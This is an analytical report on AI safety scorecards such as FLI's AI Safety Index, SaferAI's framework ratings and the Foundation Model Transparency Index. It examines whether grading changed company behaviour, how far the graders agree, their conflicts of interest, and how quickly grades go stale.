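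A question about Musk's money was relevant to the lawsuit, and FLI had received early support from him. The demand for a list of every journalist a small nonprofit had spoken to is much harder to justify as relevant. But that demand was about the restructuring, which The Midas Project had opposed in a separate campaign, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to punish the group for grading safety policies.

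Either way, the subpoena had a practical effect. Johnston told NBC News that insurers had refused to cover the group because of it. For an organisation with a few staff, that can be a bigger problem than the legal request. The Midas Project kept publishing, and accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 a few months later. The wider effect on critics is unknown, because a group's decision not to start a scorecard after seeing this would go unrecorded. OpenAI also treated FLI inconsistently, since it answered the institute's survey for the edition published that December.

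### Changes that followed criticism

Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the Future of Life Institute's first panel, said in an announcement from the institute that such an index could hold companies to their commitments and encourage them to copy more responsible competitors. Testing this requires a dated criticism, a later change by the company, and some idea of what else was happening at the time.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) is a good starting point because it lists requests for each company that FLI thought would take "relatively modest effort". These are some of the clearest cases, with one from the edition after it:

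| Criticism | What happened next | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025: xAI should strengthen its draft framework and publish test results | It published a full framework and a card for Grok 4, both dated 20 August | It had missed its own deadline in May, and the press had reported the missing card |
| July 2025: Anthropic should publish its full whistleblowing policy | By mid-2026 it had published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but its general policy was still internal | SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and OpenAI had already published its policy |
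| July 2025: Meta should do more risk assessment and publish the results | By mid-2026 it had published a safety report for its Muse Spark model | SB 53 had come into force |
| July 2025: Meta should publish its full whistleblowing policy | It still had not done so in 2026, and pointed to a public summary | No change |
| July 2025: Z.ai should publish the framework it had promised in Seoul | It still had none in July 2026 | No change |
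| December 2025: Meta was the only American company not answering the survey | It answered the next one | Its main rivals were already answering |

Meta's survey response is the easiest change to credit to FLI, since no law required it and few people outside the field were paying attention. It is also the least important for safety. More important changes, such as new frameworks and test reports, came when companies had several reasons to act at once. FLI itself connects the fuller frameworks of 2026 with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

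Press coverage, rather than grading, could plausibly explain changes in companies' whistleblowing rules. OpenAI was the first of the graded companies to publish its full whistleblowing policy, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) notes that it did so only after journalists had revealed restrictive clauses that stopped people from criticising the company. Tegmark told Kulp that Google had improved by becoming more open about its whistleblowing policy. That may be an example of improvement, but FLI, journalists and California's legislators had all been pressing companies on the subject by then, so the cause is unclear.

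FLI gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta higher scores in July 2026 than in December 2024, and OpenAI gained almost a full point. These gains don't establish that grading changed the companies' behavior, because FLI changed many of its indicators and some of its reviewers in between. OpenAI had also refused to give the first panel any information, so some of its gain could come from telling FLI more about things it was already doing.

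Companies have mostly added documents that require little sacrifice. Pausing development would require more, and four of the leading companies weakened their promises to do so while FLI was grading them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A Stanford-led team has run a similar exercise since 2023, which has produced a longer series of scores. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their models, from training data to the effects on users. It measures openness, which is only part of safety. One of its original aims, stated in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was to encourage developers to share more information.

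| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | The same 100 | A revised 100 |
| Source of evidence | The researchers searched public documents, then let companies contest the scores | Companies submitted reports | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers searched for evidence on the other six |

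The 21-point rise in seven months looks like a success. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index, along with other interventions, was driving improvement. The researchers contacted 19 developers, and 14 prepared reports. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, including how much computing power they had used for training and how they enforced their usage policies.

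This is good evidence that asking companies directly can get them to disclose information, because they published it in reports written for the index. It is weaker evidence that they changed how they work, since some of the new points came just from companies clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data.

Some of the gains also did not last. Meta's score fell by 29 points in 2025, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but did not do so for its 2025 model.

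The drop in the average exaggerates the decline. Four of the thirteen companies in 2025 were new to the index: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. The scores in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) average 21.5 for these four and 49 for the other nine, so leaving out the newcomers removes about half of the fall from 58. The researchers had also rewritten the indicators to give more attention to how companies acquire data and monitor use, so a company that disclosed the same things as before could have lost points.

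The seven companies that submitted reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Some of that gap reflects which companies choose to take part, but submitting a report also gives graders evidence they can award points for. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic lost only five points and still came fourth, so a company can do fairly well without cooperating if it already publishes a lot.

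Mistral's score of 18 also weakens its complaint about FLI. The company had defended open models as a way to let outsiders scrutinise AI, but it came near the bottom of an index that measures openness directly and awards a point for open weights.

Wan and colleagues found that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle, with scores from 31 to 46. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. IBM scored 95, so high scores were possible. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, as do the companies in second and third place, and those customers may care more about how a supplier built its model.

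The index may also have influenced developers indirectly, through legislation. Wan and colleagues report that policymakers drew on the first edition for the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress. If so, treating new laws only as a rival explanation understates what a scorecard can do, because a company that ignores a low score may later have to obey a law based on the same criteria.

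### How companies react to ratings in other industries

The best-known study of this question is *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), by Aaron Chatterji, who became OpenAI's chief economist in 2024, and Michael Toffel. They studied several hundred American companies rated on their environmental record by KLD, an agency whose ratings guided ethical investors. Companies that received poor ratings improved more on toxic emissions than the others did, especially in heavily regulated industries and where improvements were cheap.

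The design has two strengths that no AI scorecard can match yet: a comparison group and a measure of results that is separate from the rating. American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, but researchers have no equivalent figure for how dangerous an AI company's conduct is. When Meta's grade from FLI goes up, FLI has measured both the problem and the improvement.

Still, the findings fit some of what has happened in AI. Companies have mostly made the easy changes. AI21 Labs had one of the lowest scores on the transparency index in 2023, at 25, and reached 66 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI led the six companies that appeared in all three editions, then fell to the bottom of that group. The pattern could mean that poor ratings push companies to improve and good ones let them relax, but it could also be chance, because unusually high and low scores tend to move towards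 the average the next time.

The result for regulated industries suggests that SB 53 could make ratings more effective. A company may worry more about a bad grade if it thinks a regulator will read it. That would make it even harder to separate the effect of the grades from the effect of the law.

### Promising less to avoid a violation

A company can also improve its record by reducing what graders can find. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, 2007) describes this kind of response among American law schools. Some schools raised their published test score averages without changing who studied there, by moving applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which the rankings did not count.

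For an AI developer, the equivalent is to delete a numerical threshold, as xAI did with its limit on dishonesty, or to make less demanding promises in the document that is enforceable under SB 53, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. All three can now be found in violation on fewer grounds, at least under the law.

Scorecards may not have caused these changes. Competition and the possibility of a fine both give developers a stronger reason to promise less than a critical post from a nonprofit does. xAI also kept its limit for months after the press reported the failed test, which suggests that embarrassment alone did not make it delete the limit.

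How much a developer gains by disclosing information depends on what the grader counts. Saying little helps a company on a list of violations but usually hurts it on FLI's index. OpenAI's admission that it had no rule on notifying outside bodies led to a public recommendation, but it still got a B- for information sharing, while xAI, which did not answer, got a D. A company that considers both kinds of scorecard therefore has a reason to disclose a lot about its current practices and make very few commitments about future ones.

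## Judging whether a grade can be trusted

A grade can mislead because the grader misread a document, had a reason to favour a company, or relied on information that was false or is now out of date. Readers can look for most of these problems by comparing scorecards, rescoring a few items themselves, and checking the grader's funding and the scorecard's dates.

### Comparing the rankings

SaferAI's study and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) both came out in December 2025 and have five companies in common. AI Lab Watch had scored the same five in July. The numbers in brackets are ranks among these five:

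| Company | SaferAI | FLI, overall | FLI, safety frameworks only | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1) | 2.67 (1) | 2.65 (1) | 27% (1) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2) | 2.31 (2) | 2.55 (2) | 17% (3) |
| Meta | 21% (3) | 1.10 (5) | 1.62 (4) | 5% (4) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4) | 2.08 (3) | 2.45 (3) | 21% (2) |
| xAI | 16% (5) | 1.17 (4) | 1.50 (5) | 3% (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if the orders are identical and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. Between SaferAI's ranking and FLI's overall ranking, Meta moves two places, and Google DeepMind and xAI move one place each. The squares of these differences add up to 6, and the formula for five companies gives:

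1 - (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.7

Agreement this close is very weak evidence when only five companies are ranked. Of the 120 ways to order them, 14 match SaferAI's order at least this well, so a random order would do so about 12% of the time.

The correlation also depends on near ties. xAI beat Meta by 0.07 points in FLI's index. If Meta had come out ahead, the correlation would have been 0.9. If Google DeepMind had also made up the one point that separated it from Meta in SaferAI's study, the correlation would have been 1.

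The scores are more informative than the ranks. They show that the two scorecards differ mainly on Google DeepMind. FLI put it almost a full grade point above Meta and close to OpenAI, while SaferAI put it level with Meta and 13 percentage points behind OpenAI.

### Why graders disagree

Finance researchers have studied the same problem in ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared ratings from six agencies and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71. They divided the disagreement into three parts:

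- **Scope.** The agencies rated different subjects. For example, one might include lobbying and another leave it out. This accounted for 38% of the disagreement.
- **Measurement.** The agencies rated the same subject using different evidence or standards. This accounted for 56%.
- **Weight.** The agencies attached different importance to the same subjects. This accounted for only 6%.

Stelling and colleagues say their assessments of Meta and Google DeepMind differ from those of FLI and AI Lab Watch mainly because they graded only the companies' frameworks, while the other two also considered things like safety research and system cards. Meta's framework had clearer commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary language, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

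This explains a lot of the gap with AI Lab Watch, which gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to the SaferAI researchers. AI Lab Watch gave credit for research and for preparing for dangerous models, and Meta had done little to prepare for them.

Differences in scope do not fully explain the gap between SaferAI's grades and those of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's domain on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's own indicators, so both graders assessed nearly the same subjects. In that domain, the rank correlation rises to 0.9, but FLI's reviewers still put Google DeepMind 0.83 points above Meta. They liked that Google DeepMind had added manipulation and misalignment to its list of risks and planned early-warning tests to leave a safety margin. They thought Meta covered too few risks and had not made clear who could halt development.

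The remaining disagreement therefore comes from measurement or weight. Outsiders can't tell which, because FLI doesn't publish the weights its reviewers used.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that an agency's general opinion of a company seemed to affect its ratings on particular subjects. FLI's panel could have the same problem. Anthropic got the best score in all six domains in December 2025, which might mean it was better in every domain, or that reviewers who thought well of the company gave it the benefit of the doubt. In SaferAI's study, where the researchers had to score 65 narrow criteria separately, OpenAI beat Anthropic in two of the four dimensions.

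When two scorecards disagree about a company, a reader should find the criteria that cause the difference before deciding which to believe. For example, SaferAI's 20% is more useful for judging what Google DeepMind has promised, while FLI's scorecard is more useful for learning about the company's research or testing.

There is also reason to be somewhat suspicious when scorecards agree. All three groups put Anthropic first, but they read many of the same company documents, and FLI used material from the other two. If Anthropic's documents were misleading, all three could have made the same mistake.

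### Reproducing a score

A grade is easier to trust if someone else can follow the same steps and reach roughly the same result. The scorecards differ in how much they publish:

| Scorecard | Reasons for the scores | Who scored | Agreement between graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Published for all 780 scores | One researcher per criterion, with two reviewers | No figure |
| FLI | Evidence published, with a summary of reviewers' comments | A panel whose individual grades are confidential | No figure |
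| AI Lab Watch | Notes and weights published | One person | Does not apply |
| White House study | Published for all 480 scores | Two researchers, separately | 75.6% before discussion |

The White House study is the only one of these with a measured rate of agreement, and guessing alone would have produced about 50.2% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for such luck, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

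(0.756 - 0.502) / (1 - 0.502) = 0.51

A kappa of 0 means the scorers agreed no more often than they would have by guessing, and 1 means they always agreed. These two scorers' kappa was about halfway between, even though they only had to choose between yes and no. Graders who choose among seven percentages or thirteen letter grades would probably match exactly even less often, though many of their differences would be small.

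Stelling and colleagues discussed their scores until few disagreements remained. This can catch mistakes, but it doesn't show how much two people would differ if they scored the same framework independently. To measure that, a grader has to collect separate scores before the discussion.

SaferAI's ratings from July 2025 put the five companies in the same order as its December study, and no total differed by more than two points. This suggests that the team applies its method consistently. It is weaker evidence that another team would reach the same scores, because a team can repeat its own mistakes.

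A rough calculation shows what gap between two companies' totals is too small to matter. Suppose each of SaferAI's 65 scores is typically off by 12 points, about half the distance between 25% and 50%. If the errors were independent and the criteria had equal weights, each company's total would typically be off by about 1.5 points, and the difference between two companies by about 2. SaferAI's unequal weights would make both figures somewhat larger.

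On that assumption, SaferAI's results can't establish whether Anthropic's framework (34%) is better than OpenAI's (33%), or Meta's (21%) better than Google DeepMind's (20%). The gap between OpenAI and Meta is much too large to come from random errors. The calculation leaves out errors that affect all of one company's scores, such as those made by a scorer who consistently reads that company's vague wording generously.

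A single reviewer can change a company's rank in FLI's results. In the Winter 2025 edition, FLI required at least three reviewers to grade each domain. With only three, one reviewer giving Meta a C instead of a D in two domains would have raised its overall score by 0.11, enough to move it from sixth place to fourth. Readers can therefore infer very little from Meta's sixth place, though they can trust that it scored well below the top three.

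Confidentiality may help reviewers grade frankly, particularly if they work with the companies. But FLI could publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without naming the reviewers. Readers would then know whether a C meant that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B and half gave a D.

A reader can also test a scorecard directly. For SaferAI's, the reader can pick ten criteria, read the quoted passages without looking at the scores, and score each criterion with the published checklist. If the reader's scores are often two steps away from SaferAI's, the reader should not rely on small differences in the totals.

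### SaferAI's work for G42

SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third out of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes, one attached to the overall results.

This could affect the ranking even if the researchers did not favour G42. A company that gets help from its future examiner will probably cover more of the examiner's checklist than one that writes its framework alone. Such help may well produce a better framework, but it makes G42's place above Meta and Google DeepMind less impressive.

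SaferAI published its reasoning, so an outsider can rescore G42 and see whether it still comes third. It would also help to know whether the people who advised G42 scored its framework. The conflict of interest doesn't affect the comparison of the five companies above, because G42 isn't one of them.

### FLI's campaigning

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an advocacy group as well as a grader. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, FLI describes the present course as "unchecked and reckless AI development" and says it is working to get AI companies regulated. An organisation with these views has an interest in finding that companies are unsafe.

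Outside experts assign the grades, which gives FLI's staff less control over them, but the staff choose the experts, the indicators and the evidence. Of the ten indicators on information sharing, one is for answering FLI's own survey and another is for endorsing FLI's superintelligence statement.

The survey indicator could have put xAI ahead of Meta in the Winter 2025 ranking. xAI answered the survey, Meta didn't, and xAI finished 0.07 points ahead. If a reviewer weighted the domain's ten indicators equally, getting an A instead of an F for answering would add 0.4 points to the domain score and 0.07 to the overall score. In July 2026, Meta answered and xAI didn't, but Meta led by 0.67 points, far more than answering the survey could add.

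There is a good case for rewarding companies that answer, because the public gets information it would not otherwise have. The case is much weaker for grading companies on whether they support FLI's own statement. FLI could report who signed without counting signatures in the score.

FLI's political views affect a third indicator, which covers how companies engage with proposed safety laws. In December 2025, FLI recommended that OpenAI and Google DeepMind lobby less against state AI safety laws. A reader who thinks those laws are badly designed may not see lobbying against them as a sign of poor safety.

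In 2026, FLI added military work to its domain on current harms. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the panel's criticism of defence contracts isn't evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe.

### Money and personal ties

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, FLI takes no money from governments, big technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, such as Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Musk paid for its first research grants shortly after it was founded in 2014. Vitalik Buterin, its largest donor by far, has no role in its decisions.

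The most serious question about whether FLI's grades can be trusted involves Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has been on FLI's board since the start and has donated to it. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). Anthropic has come first in every edition of FLI's index since July 2025.

FLI responds that Tallinn is one of five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. He isn't on the panel that assigns the grades, and SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also rank Anthropic first. These are good reasons to doubt that he influenced the result. But on its finances page, FLI mentions his donations and not his investment in a company that it grades. To judge the conflict properly, a reader would need to know whether he still holds shares and has any say over the index.

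FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. So it is also worth checking whether a reviewer's employer receives money from FLI.

FLI says that it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know "who is really funding" its critics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Encode's Nathan Calvin said OpenAI seemed unable to believe that the group's staff simply cared about the issue.

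OpenAI had subpoenaed FLI too, and still came second in the next two editions. A grudge against the company therefore seems unlikely, or at least seems to have had little effect on its ranking. Readers can't check whether Revanur graded OpenAI more harshly than other reviewers did, because the individual grades are confidential.

Another tie could have favored xAI. The Center for AI Safety, whose director Dan Hendrycks has advised the company, helped run some of the benchmarks behind FLI's grades for current harms. xAI got an F in that domain, so there is no sign that it benefited.

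Futurism reported that Johnston denied Musk had funded The Midas Project, writing, "We've never spoken with or taken funding from Musk and ilk." Outsiders can't fully confirm this, because the public accounts that American charities must file each year usually leave out donors' names.

AI Lab Watch had no funding to declare, but a commenter on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* said they had mistaken its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, for Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic. A short statement of employment, investments and past work for the graded companies would prevent such confusion on any scorecard.

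These ties are a reason to check the items in which the grader had an interest, though none of them shows that a particular grade is wrong. They are also a reason to prefer scorecards that publish enough for readers to do that checking.

### Evidence that comes from the companies

Graders depend heavily on what companies write about themselves. SaferAI takes frameworks at face value, and the White House study accepted only companies' own publications. The Future of Life Institute also uses journalism and outside tests, but acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true.

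Suppose a company reports that outside experts tested its model for two weeks before release. A grader can confirm that the system card contains the claim and may be able to ask the testers about it. But if the testers have signed an agreement not to discuss their work, the grader has only the company's word. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had acknowledged restrictions on what outside testers could publish before a model's release.

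A company can mislead graders without making false claims, for example by publishing ten accurate test results and leaving out an eleventh that would have changed the grade. Scorecards that penalise missing evidence reduce this problem only for tests that the grader knows to look for.

Outside benchmarks are the main evidence that doesn't rely on a company's own account, because researchers can run them independently. FLI uses four sets of them, which would make up about 7% of a company's overall score in the July 2026 edition if reviewers weighted all the indicators in the current harms domain equally. One reviewer of the Winter edition recommended taking the results "with a grain of salt" because the tests are narrow and companies sometimes game them.

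A reader can sort the evidence behind a grade by who could confirm it. An outsider can check a published threshold or a release date, and other researchers can repeat a benchmark. Claims about internal security or monitoring usually have no outside check. Two companies may receive the same grade even though one grade rests much more on such claims than the other.

### How quickly grades go out of date

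Most grades were already missing something important on the day they came out, or soon afterwards:

| Scorecard | Evidence up to | Examples of what it missed |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, Summer 2025 | Early July 2025 | The release of Grok 4, and OpenAI's commitment to sign the EU's Code of Practice |
| AI Lab Watch | September 2025 | Every model released since |
| FLI, Winter 2025 | 8 November 2025 | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 |
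| SaferAI's study | Late 2025 | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| FLI, Summer 2026 | 3 June 2026 | xAI's new framework, and OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face breach |

The Winter 2025 edition graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI partly on their main models at the time. FLI noted that all four companies had released newer models by the time it published the grades. Some of the evidence, such as a company's legal structure, was still current, but the evidence on dangerous capability tests was for models that many users would soon stop using.

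xAI's framework shows how age can hide a change for the worse. FLI gave the company a D for safety frameworks in July 2026, using evidence from before 3 June. On 30 June xAI replaced its framework with one that had no numerical limit on dishonesty. The D was therefore for a stricter document than the one in force when most readers saw the grade.

Old grades stay online, and other groups quote them. Stelling and colleagues compare their results with AI Lab Watch's scores and describe the index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as having 33 indicators. The Winter 2025 edition had 35, so they apparently used an earlier one. FLI still uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, but its staff add work published since the site's last update.

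An old grade is still the right one for judging what a company was doing at the time. Before using it to describe the company today, readers should check whether the company has since released a major model, rewritten its framework or had a serious incident. Quoting the evidence date with the grade makes this easier. Readers who see "FLI gave OpenAI a C on evidence up to 3 June 2026," for example, know that the grade doesn't cover anything OpenAI disclosed in August.
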